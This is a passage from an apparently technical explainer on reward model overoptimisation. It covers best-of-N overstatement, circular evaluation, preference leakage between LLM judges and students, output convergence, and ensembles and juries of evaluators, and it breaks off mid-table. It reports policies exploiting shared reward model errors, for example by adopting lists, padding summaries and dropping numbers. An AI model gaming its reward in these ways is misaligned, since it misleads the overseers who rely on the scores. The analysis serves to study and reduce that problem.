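v is not always the variance, and the difference matters most for rare, large errors. In the opening example, the error has a variance of only 0.36. Using that as v would limit the overstatement to 2.0 for 256 responses, but the actual figure is about 5.5. The example needs a v of about 3.8, nearly eleven times the variance. A team that measured only the typical size of a reward model's errors would badly underestimate the risk.

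The proof doesn't require independent candidates. It also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the same limit on errors holds at every step. Training can break this condition, because a policy that learns from the scores may produce more and more of the responses the reward model overrates. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee doesn't cover training in which this happens.

### One reward model through a whole pipeline

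The same reasoning applies when one reward model filters training data and later grades the result. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, so their sum, the score, has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. A team keeps the top tenth of responses by score.

The top tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept responses score 1.755 × 1.414 = 2.48 above average. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of that, or 1.24. Selecting with a perfect evaluator would have raised quality by 1.755.

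The team then trains a policy that learns to write responses like the ones it kept, with the same average quality and the same features that the reward model overrates. The grade depends on which evaluator the team uses:

| Evaluator used for grading | Reported gain | Real gain | Correlation with quality before filtering | Correlation with quality after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same reward model | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
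| Another, with an error correlation of 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.24 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Another, with independent errors | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

An error correlation of 0.5 means that half of each evaluator's error variance is shared. The second evaluator's score therefore excludes the first one's individual error of 0.62 but includes the shared error, which is also 0.62. The second score would make the result look more trustworthy but still overstate the gain by half.

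The last column shows another problem with using the same model. Among the kept responses, those of lower quality needed a larger error to pass the filter. Filtering has already removed the clearest quality differences that the reward model could detect, so its score is a poor guide to those that remain. An evaluator with independent errors is no more accurate before filtering, but it loses less accuracy on the filtered responses.

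The example depends on several assumptions:

- Quality and error vary equally. In general, the real share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If error has half the standard deviation of quality, 80% of the gain is real. If it has twice the standard deviation, only 20% is real. This is a problem for a policy whose answers are all about equally good, because there are then few differences in quality for the reward model to find.
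- Quality and error are independent. If they have a correlation of −0.5 instead, half of the gain is still real, but the reported gain falls to 1.76 and the real gain to 0.88.
- The errors are normally distributed. If a few responses have very large errors, as in the opening example, stricter filtering can lower quality instead of raising it.
- The policy learns the overrated features. A preference for long or heavily formatted answers is easy to pass on. If the errors were accidents of particular responses, the policy wouldn't repeat them, and even the same reward model would report only about 1.24 on new answers.

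### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when the evaluator also helped to select or train the system it grades, as in Tejaswi and colleagues' training experiment. Their method beat an established reinforcement learning algorithm by up to 0.90 points, a relative improvement of about 70%, when scored by the reward model used in training. Part of that gain may be real, but the score alone can't show how much. The comparison may still be unfair even though both methods used the same reward model, because the method that optimises harder may also exploit more of the reward model's errors.

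The problem is less obvious in papers that use a public reward model as the "gold" measure of true quality. If the gold model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the model under test, the researchers in the pipeline example would see a gain of 2.48 on the model under test and 1.86 on the gold model. They would conclude that a quarter of the reported gain was false, when half of it was. An overoptimisation curve measured this way could also peak too late, because the gold score would keep rising as the policy exploited the shared error.

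Such papers can still show how one evaluator's score changes as a policy optimises for another, which is often their purpose. They are weaker evidence about how people would rate the results. Repeating the analysis with a different gold model, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* did by replacing ArmoRM with a Skywork model, helps only to the extent that the two models' errors differ. These two may share some errors, because Skywork used ArmoRM's scores to choose some of the labels in its first dataset.

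### Preference leakage

Circularity can also arise when one model writes the training data and a related model grades the result. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies this with LLM judges. The paper uses the term for an inflated score that a judge gives a "student" model because of the judge's relationship to the model that generated the student's training data. Unlike ordinary contamination, this requires no overlap between training and test data.

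The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both generators and judges. Each generator answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained separate copies of two language models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The judges then compared the students in pairs on two sets of test questions. For each student, the researchers calculated

leakage = (win rate from its own generator − win rate from the other judge) / (sum of the two win rates)

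They then averaged this over the two students in a pair. If each student wins 62% of comparisons when its own generator is the judge and 38% when the other student's generator is, the score is 24%.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6%. With these students, the researchers also varied the relationship between judge and generator:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
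|---|---|
| Judge and generator are the same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The training method mattered too. The 23.6% came from training on the generators' written answers. When the generators only labelled which of two responses was better and the team trained with DPO, the score was 5.2%. The second method is closer to how teams use reward models to label data. Li and colleagues tested no reward models, so it is unclear whether a reward model would favour models trained on its labels by a similar amount.

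Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When another language model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic features, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small trained classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a text is therefore a poor test for leakage.

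GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for the two kinds of student, but this doesn't prove that those judges were unbiased. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it is good at detecting individual bias but can't detect bias they share. If both favour the same student for the same bad reason, the score is zero.

A difference between two judges also doesn't show which of them is wrong, so Li and colleagues ran a further test with human labels. GPT-4 judged comparisons between one of its students and another model. It wrongly preferred its student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other model. Correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

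### Whether pipelines converge on the same outputs

If many teams optimise against one reward model, their policies may also grow more alike. The usual training objective, the score minus a drift penalty, has a known best solution that Khalaf and colleagues describe:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / λ)

The PPO runs described earlier set the penalty's weight λ to 0.05. At that weight, if one answer scores only 0.15 higher than another, optimisation multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e³, or about 20.

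Take two policies that complete the sentence "Time is a ..." with "river", "thief" or "weaver". The first starts with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and the second with 20%, 20% and 60%. Their outputs match 28% of the time. If both train against a reward model that scores "river" 0.15 higher than the other words, each produces "river" 83% of the time, and their outputs match 71% of the time. If the second policy's reward model instead scores "weaver" 0.15 higher, their outputs match only 6% of the time. Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, but the example shows that a very small shared preference could be enough to make different policies produce the same output most of the time.

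Language models from different companies give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected responses to 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 language models and measured their similarity by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For 25 models studied in detail, the average similarity between two models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page.

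Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear. They suggest shared data sources and training on text from other language models, but didn't test whether the models shared a reward model. They also found that reward models matched human ratings less well when responses were of similar overall quality but people's tastes differed. Training many policies against such a model could favour one kind of response over others that people like equally, but they didn't train any policies to test this.

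The similarity figures also overstate the convergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two responses to the same request have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, which they took as the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither study has a reliable comparison with human answers, and people might also often compare time to a river, since the metaphor is very old.

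*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided the problem of measuring similarity by asking for single words. It gave 105 language models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and in 28 of the 96 categories one word made up at least 80% of the answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories with human data. This is the stronger evidence of convergence, although reward models usually score much longer responses.

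The timing is evidence against reward models being the main cause of similar responses. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) measured how similar a model's responses to the same request were after each stage of training in two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. The responses were already very similar after instruction training, before any training on preferences or rewards, and the later stages made them only modestly more similar. Parikh also found that instruction training caused the largest shift towards the common answers, but cites other work that attributes the loss of variety to preference training.

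Fortier and colleagues then tried to change a model's favourite metaphors by adding examples to its instruction data. A single example could strengthen a metaphor the model already used often, but the model adopted a comparison of time to a sandwich only after they added five to seven copies of the example. They conclude that the preferences come mostly from the base model's original training and that instruction training brings them out.

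This doesn't rule out a contribution from shared reward models. Fortier and colleagues measured similarity within each model, not between models trained by different teams. Both model families used verifiable rewards in their last stage, so the study doesn't show what reinforcement learning against a public reward model would have added. Teams may also use reward models to choose instruction data, and some of the influence would then come before the first measurement. Fortier and colleagues used scores from the Tülu 3 reward model to decide which version of each trained model to keep.

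No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a shared reward model on convergence. A suitable experiment would make two sets of copies of several different language models, then train one set against a single reward model and the other against different reward models of similar accuracy. If sharing causes convergence, the outputs in the first set should become more alike than those in the second. The researchers would also need to compare the exact answers or ideas, since a similarity score could rise only because the language models had adopted the same format.

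## What a varied set of evaluators buys

Instead of relying on one reward model, a team can score each response with several evaluators and combine the results. Researchers call such a set an ensemble, or a panel or jury if its members are LLM judges. It can help in three ways:

- Better choices: the response that the team keeps has higher true quality.
- Honest reporting: the score of that response overstates its quality by less.
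- Warning: when the evaluators disagree about a response, the team has a reason to check it.

A team can get one of these benefits without the others. In the earlier pipeline example, grading with an independent reward model lowered the reported gain from 2.48 to the true 1.24 but did not improve the responses.

### How far averaging reduces errors

The simplest way to combine J evaluators is to average their scores. If each evaluator's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has variance

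σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

This is the formula behind the effective number of judges, rearranged to separate the variance that more evaluators can remove from the variance they can't. The first term shrinks towards zero as J grows, while the second rises towards ρ. For four evaluators with an error correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 of a single evaluator's. Adding evaluators of the same kind can't reduce it below 0.5, so the first four achieve three quarters of the possible reduction.

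In best-of-N selection, the limit on overstatement is √(2 × v × ln K). For the average of four evaluators, v = 0.625, so with K = 256 responses, v × ln K is 3.47, or ln 32. The average therefore has the same limit with 256 responses as one evaluator has with 32. The average of an unlimited number of these evaluators, also with 256 responses, would have the same limit as one evaluator with 16.

The next table gives the actual results of picking the best of 256 responses, when quality and error are independent and normal and each has a variance of 1:

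| Evaluators averaged | Error variance | Quality of the pick | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Four, error correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.22 | 1.39 |
| Unlimited number, error correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.25 | 2.53 | 0.63 |
| A perfect evaluator | 0 | 2.83 | 0 |

Four correlated evaluators cut the overstatement by 31% but raise quality by only 11%. In this model the overstatement equals the quality of the pick multiplied by the error variance, so it falls almost as much as the variance does, while quality improves more slowly. A large drop in overstatement therefore doesn't mean that a team's choices have improved as much.

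The formula also explains the warning, because disagreement reflects the errors that averaging reduces, not the shared error that remains. With four evaluators, averaging removes 0.375 of the variance, which is exactly the average squared distance of the four scores from their mean.

### The first ensemble experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. They followed Gao and colleagues in using a large "gold" reward model in place of people, and trained proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on its labels. The five proxies in each ensemble had the same base model and data, and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs they also mislabelled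 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between annotators.

They compared three ways of combining scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the models' scores. Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 9, 3 and 3, and give response B 4.5 each. The mean favours A by 5 to 4.5, and the minimum favours B by 4.5 to 3. With a penalty of half the variance, A falls to 1 while B stays at 4.5, so B wins again. The two conservative rules protect against one model's large overestimate, but if all three models give a bad response a 9, every rule selects it.

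In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model. With the mislabelled pairs, the improvement reached about 75%. Averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation in that noisier setting, but the conservative rules did not. With PPO, the conservative rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small drift penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Adding a fourth model to the ensemble helped, but adding a fifth made little difference.

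The experiment also gives some evidence that disagreement among the members can serve as a warning. When a policy was trained against the mean of their scores, the variance among those scores rose about threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With noisy labels and the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. Policies trained on the mean were apparently moving towards responses that some members overrated and others did not.

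These gains are probably larger than a user of leading public reward models would get. Ensembles reduce individual errors, which are large in small proxies trained on noisy labels. The mislabelling also imitated disagreement among annotators rather than a shared taste for long answers. Like Gao and colleagues' experiment, this one counted errors that the proxies shared with the gold model as quality.

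### Different pretraining and different fine-tuning

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the source of variety matters. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined each version's starting weights and which part of the same text collection it learned from. They then fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare five reward models with different pretraining to five that shared their pretraining but had different fine-tuning seeds.

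The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest scored 71.4% on pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they behaved very differently under optimisation. When two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not.

Ensembles with different pretraining also made better choices. The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model:

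| Reward models used for selection (3 billion parameters each) | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so its errors could resemble theirs. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2 as the judge, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining were clearly better for summaries, but for helpful answers the difference between the two kinds could have been due to chance.

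The same study measured how much shared pretraining hides overstatement. A reward model that picked the best of 64 summaries gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other reward models with the same pretraining scored those picks at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them at 2.35. The models with the same pretraining therefore revealed an overstatement of 0.25, less than half of the 0.53 revealed by the models with different pretraining. Even 2.35 may be too high, because all of the models learned from the same preferences.

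In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining overoptimised least often, but they did not prevent it. The researchers found five habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded:

- Policies trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, whether annotators had preferred them or not, but the share rose to roughly 50% under the ensemble.
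- Policies trained to summarise Reddit posts wrote summaries twice as long.
- They also copied passages from the post that were twice as long.
- Policies trained to summarise news accurately wrote shorter summaries.
- They also left out numbers, which made the summaries less specific and harder to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when training moves the policy far from the preference data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the optimal policy for the members' average reward. That average approaches true quality if the members' errors are unbiased, but if they share a bias, the policy learns it.

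The best rule seems to depend on how erratic the individual members are. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although conservative rules did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were small. Coste and colleagues found the clearest advantage for conservative rules with small models and noisy labels. Both results make sense if conservative rules mainly protect against large individual errors, which weak reward models are more likely to make.

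Different seeds add only a little variety. Public reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ much more in their pretraining, so an ensemble of them might do better. But many of them learned from the same preference data, and in the Skywork team's labelling experiment, adding a second base model trained on the same data barely improved the results.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

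An ensemble has to run every member on every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights into one model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. A policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single unaveraged reward model.

Weight averaging works only when the models share their pretraining, because otherwise the same position in two networks can have unrelated functions. A team therefore can't use it to merge a Llama reward model with a Gemma one, or to get the variety in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

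### An audit of 31 panels

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five public reward models, from single models to the full set. They used 320 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset and sampled 32 answers to each from a language model with 360 million parameters. Because the problems have known solutions, they could measure true quality by whether each answer was correct. They set aside 120 problems for the final test and used others to adjust the scores and choose the weights.

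Averaging the scores of all five reward models picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems. This was 2.8 percentage points more than the individual models achieved on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). Averaging also reduced overstatement by 0.107 on the adjusted score scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139). The evidence that averaging reduces overstatement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it picks correct answers more often.

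Five other rules showed no clear advantage over the plain mean in picking correct answers. The minimum, the variance penalty and a rule that set weights from the correlations between errors each picked correct answers on 10.8% of the 120 test problems, one more than the mean. The widest gap was with the reward model that had looked best on the earlier problems. It picked correct answers on 7.5% of the test problems, three fewer than the mean, and that difference could be chance. However, it showed clearly more overstatement than the mean.

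The 7.5% is also barely above the 7.2% for an average single model. A team can benefit from the best member of a set only if it can identify that member beforehand, and here the earlier problems were little help in doing so.

The setting is narrow. Three of the five reward models were versions of DeBERTa, a much older and smaller language model, and none came from the top of a current leaderboard. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, and for most problems none of its 32 answers was right. A team with known solutions would check the answers directly, so the result is mainly a hint about tasks that no program can check.

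An older test by the same researchers, which used another reward model to measure quality, found a similar imbalance between the two benefits. Using a panel of four reward models instead of one cut overstatement by 33% for one language model and 46% for another, but reduced the shortfall from the best available response by only 10% and 16%. These figures come from comparing one particular model with one panel, so some of the difference may come from which models were in the panel.

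### Juries and their baselines

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, reported that a jury of three small LLM judges (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) did better than one large judge, GPT-4. Kohli found that a panel of nine was no better than its best member. The two findings are compatible because the first compares a panel with a large judge outside it, and the second compares a panel with its own best member.

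Verga and colleagues' own results show how much the baseline matters. On three sets of factual questions, the judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, for which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect:

| Questions | GPT-4 | Average jury member | Best jury member | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
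| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The jury beats GPT-4 easily, but so does its average member on every set. The jury scores 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member on two sets and 0.006 lower on the third. Most of its advantage over GPT-4 therefore comes from GPT-4's weakness at this task, which was partly due to the instructions. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

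The jury did better on another task, ranking language models in the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs, compared with 0.88 for its two best members and 0.82 for GPT-4. Judges tend to favour their own family's answers, and a jury from three companies dilutes each preference. Across two sets of questions that take several searches to answer, the jury's errors in estimating different models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. For ranking language models, this consistency matters more than a slightly better verdict on each answer.

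Kohli describes Verga and colleagues' baseline as the average individual judge, but their main comparison is with GPT-4, and their tables list every member separately. Kohli's own baseline, the best member in hindsight, is the hardest to beat. A team choosing one member in advance will get a result somewhere between the average member's and the best one's, depending on how well it can tell them apart.

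The members' relative strength matters too. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and one is right 90% of the time and the other two 80%. A majority vote is right 92.8% of the time, so the panel beats its best member. If the two weaker judges are right only 70% of the time, the vote is right 86.8% of the time, and the best judge alone would do better. Shared errors make it even harder for a panel to beat its best member. Chen found that combining models rarely beats the best single model, but that a varied group beats a group of similar models when the members are equally good.

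### Modelling the causes of shared error

If all the judges on a panel favor long answers, neither an average nor a majority vote will correct for it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate such shared preferences from quality without correct labels. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of hidden factors, which are quality and confounders such as length or style that affect several judges at once.

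For numerical scores, the method has four steps:

1. It calculates how strongly each pair of judges' scores are related once the other judges' scores are known.
2. It splits these relationships into a few direct links between particular judges and a broad pattern that a small number of hidden factors could produce.
3. It extracts the factors from the broad pattern and treats the strongest one as quality.
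4. It weights the judges by how closely their scores follow that factor.

A second version, for verdicts such as "safe" or "unsafe", sorts the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It then uses patterns across all three groups to estimate how the judges score good and bad items, with and without a confounder.

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 LLM judges of up to 14 billion parameters. The first version had the smallest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings, between 5% and 33% below that of a plain average. The paper's headline figure is a 26.8% reduction relative to majority voting on the UltraFeedback dataset. A plain average was already much better than voting on that dataset, and the reduction relative to the average is 9%.

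On six datasets with verdicts or preferences, the second version beat a plain average every time, by 1 to 13 percentage points. The first version beat the average on only three of them. On one set of Reddit preferences it scored 54.3%, compared with 63.4% for the average, so applying the wrong version can be worse than simply averaging.

The method depends on quality being the strongest factor the judges share. That assumption is reasonable for a dataset whose responses range from terrible to excellent. It is less safe after selection, when the remaining responses are similar in quality but still vary in style. It could also fail for a panel of reward models like those whose scores on RM-Bench depended more on elaborate style than on correctness. The method would then measure style instead of quality and give the most weight to the most biased members. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a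 small set of human ratings to identify which factor is quality if there is any doubt.

Afrin and Shihab included the first version in their audit. That version picked one fewer correct answer than the plain mean did, a meaningless difference, and overestimated its picks more. Only five reward models were used, which may have been too few to separate the factors.

### What variety costs

A varied set often has to include weaker evaluators. Suppose a good evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Taking an equal-weighted average with a second evaluator whose errors are independent reduces the error only if the second one's standard deviation is below 1.73. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to 1.30, so evaluators with more similar mistakes need to be closer in accuracy for the average to help. Unequal weights can keep a weak member from doing harm, but a team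 needs labelled examples to set those weights.

The scores also have to be comparable, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure. If one model scores two responses 1 and 2 while another scores them 104 and 102, the minimum always comes from the first model, so the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulled the scores for each pair towards zero. A team that downloads finished reward models can instead subtract each model's average score for the prompt. It should also rescale the scores so that every model's have the same spread, or the model with the widest range will dominate the mean.

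The computation needed depends on where the variety comes from. Five reward models of the same size take about five times as much computation to run as one. Pretraining a separate base model for each would be impractical for most teams, but public models from different families already provide that variety. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a single reward model with three output layers, which takes less computation than three separate models. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, this design reduced overoptimisation much as three separate models did. But the three outputs depend on the same internal representation of the text, so they are likely to share any errors it causes.

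Using several evaluators can also save money if they replace a much larger one. Verga and colleagues' jury cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4 at early 2024 prices.

In reinforcement learning, an ensemble drawn from several families may cause problems because it will always contain some reward models of a different lineage from the policy. Malik and colleagues got poor results when they trained a policy with such models. No published experiment seems to show whether averaging them with a matching reward model removes the problem. A mismatch doesn't always ruin training, since a small PaLM 2 policy improved when Eisenstein and colleagues trained it with T5 reward models, which come from a different family. Lineage is less of a concern for best-of-N selection, where Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models performed best.

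### Voting or separate jobs

A team with two evaluators doesn't have to average them. It can select responses with one and keep the other for grading. The table compares these arrangements for the best of 256 responses, under the same assumptions as before:

| Arrangement | Error correlation | True quality | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote, and their average is reported | 0 | 2.31 | 3.46 |
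| One selects, the other grades | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both vote, and their average is reported | 0.5 | 2.14 | 3.74 |
| One selects, the other grades | 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Having evaluators vote picks better responses, while using one evaluator to select and another to grade brings the reported quality closer to the true quality. As the evaluators' errors become more alike, voting loses much of its advantage in quality, and the separate grader's scores become less accurate. With three evaluators, a team can get some of both benefits by letting two vote and keeping the third for grading. If all the errors are independent, this arrangement gives a true and reported quality of 2.31.

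The grader should be the evaluator that differs most from the others, even if it isn't the most accurate. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, PaLM 2 revealed more overoptimisation than the larger T5 reward model, which was trained on the same preferences as the models it was checking. The team also has to avoid using the grader for other decisions. If the team trains twenty policies and keeps the one that the grader scores highest, that score is likely to be too high because it was used to choose the policy.

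A team can also divide the work among evaluators by subject. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B was much better than Malik and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter reward model at checking whether an answer stayed on the question, but much worse at checking facts. Using each model only for the task it does well keeps the weaker model's scores from diluting the better one's. The Apertus team divided the work in a similar way, using a reward model for ordinary prompts and an LLM judge with a written charter for controversial ones. The drawback is that no other evaluator can correct a specialist's mistakes, so if a team relies on one model for safety, any harmful answer that model approves will pass.

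A panel can also include evaluators that each score only one aspect of a response. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 short programs of this kind, scoring aspects such as structure or readability. They added the programs to a panel of LLM judges one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the error on a small labelled set. Performance was best with eight programs, when CARE's error was 15.2% lower than that of majority voting. The programs were crude, but a program that counts headings or measures sentence length is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. The procedure needed the labelled set because the judges' scores alone could not have shown which programs to keep.

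## What agreement cannot show and outside checks can

If all the evaluators on a panel make the same mistake, a team cannot tell it from a real difference in quality by looking at their scores, however large the panel is. The team needs other evidence to find the mistake.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove this from four premises:

1. An evaluator's score for a response is the response's true quality, plus an offset that is the same for every response to that prompt, plus an error that depends on the response.
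2. Each evaluator's errors average zero over the responses to a prompt, because the offset absorbs any constant part.
3. The team sees the scores, but not the quality or the errors.
4. The team knows nothing else about how quality and error vary between responses.

Now take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero for each prompt. Add it to quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error:

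score = quality + offset + error = (quality + h) + offset + (error − h)

The scores stay the same and the new errors still average zero, so both versions satisfy the premises. But the panel's average error has changed by h. Both versions fit the scores equally well, and adding evaluators doesn't help, because the same step works for their errors too.

Suppose three judges score a short and a long answer to one prompt:

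| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three judges | 4, 5, 6 | 8, 7, 6 |
| Quality, if the judges share no error | 5 | 7 |
| Their errors in that case | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Quality, if all three overrate length | 7 | 5 |
| Their errors in that case | −3, −2, −1 | 3, 2, 1 |

The panel scores the long answer higher in both cases, which is correct in one and wrong in the other. The judges' scores and level of disagreement are identical across the two cases, so any rule for combining the scores gives the same result.

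A team can learn more from the scores by adding an assumption. CARE, for example, assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges share, but the team can't confirm this from the scores. The argument shows that the scores would look the same if shared errors were large, but not that they are large.

### What disagreement does reveal

Disagreement within a panel of reward models reflects only their individual errors, so a team that chooses the panel with less disagreement can end up with the worse one. In one panel of four, for example, the models share an error with a variance of 1, and each has an individual error with a variance of 0.1. The average squared distance of their scores from the panel's mean is 0.075, and the error variance of the average score is 1.025. A second panel of four has no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 1. Its disagreement is ten times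 as large, at 0.75, but the error variance of its average score is only 0.25.

In experiments with reward models, disagreement was only weakly linked to error. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to judge summaries, starting every member from the same pretrained model. They measured error against a reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. These figures may overstate the link, because any mistake the ensemble shared with the reference model didn't count as an error.

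Gleave and Irving also tested whether a team could use disagreement among panel members to choose which comparisons to send to people. A reward model trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen this way was no more accurate than one trained on comparisons chosen at random. They suspect that the members were too similar, so a panel with more varied pretraining might do better. Their models were small, and they tested only summaries.

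Comparing judges with people can reveal errors that the judges share. On the MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were false "contradiction" labels, although that label was correct for only 16.5% of all items. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and all three LLM judges graded more harshly than people on six of seven datasets with graded scales. On one of these, HelpSteer2, the judges' agreement averaged 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the harshness could reflect different grading conventions rather than error.

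### One noisy check and two

An outside check usually contains errors of its own. Random noise in a single check, such as a human rating, looks like a mistake that all the evaluators share. The noise adds its own variance to the estimated error variance but doesn't change how much the evaluators disagree with each other.

A second check with unrelated noise removes this effect. The team estimates the panel's error twice, by subtracting each check in turn from the panel's average score, and averages the product of the two estimates:

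average of (error − noise₁) × (error − noise₂) = error variance

Multiplying out the brackets gives the squared error and three products of unrelated quantities, each of which averages zero. Afrin and Shihab confirmed the result in a simulation with four evaluators, where the true error variance was 0.625:

| Noise variance of each check | Estimate from one check | Estimate from two checks |
|---|---|---|
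| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The method gives false reassurance if the checks share the panel's errors. For example, if both checks overrate long answers exactly as much as the panel does, subtraction removes that error from the estimate. Two more language models are therefore a poor choice of checks.

Real checks are far from this ideal. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models as stand-ins for true quality, and the models' scores correlated negatively on open-ended prompts. If each score were true quality plus unrelated noise, that should happen only by chance. Even on GSM8K problems where at least one of the eight sampled answers was correct, the two models ranked a correct answer first only 73% and 66% of the time.

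A firm guarantee would also need a great deal of data. For GSM8K, the researchers used the known solution as one check and a reward model as the other, with a pair of answers to each of 80 problems. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was

4 × √(ln 40 / (2 × 80)) = 0.61

The 4 comes from the range of the scores and the 40 from accepting a 2.5% risk of error. The allowance was so large that the guarantee was useless in all 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of answers. Reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. The formula assumes almost nothing about the errors except their range, so a team willing to assume more could use fewer pairs.

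### Four outside checks

| Check | What it covers | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifiers and tests | Known answers, code, formal proofs | Very low per answer, once someone has written the test | Rejects correct answers in unusual forms, or accepts faults it doesn't test for |
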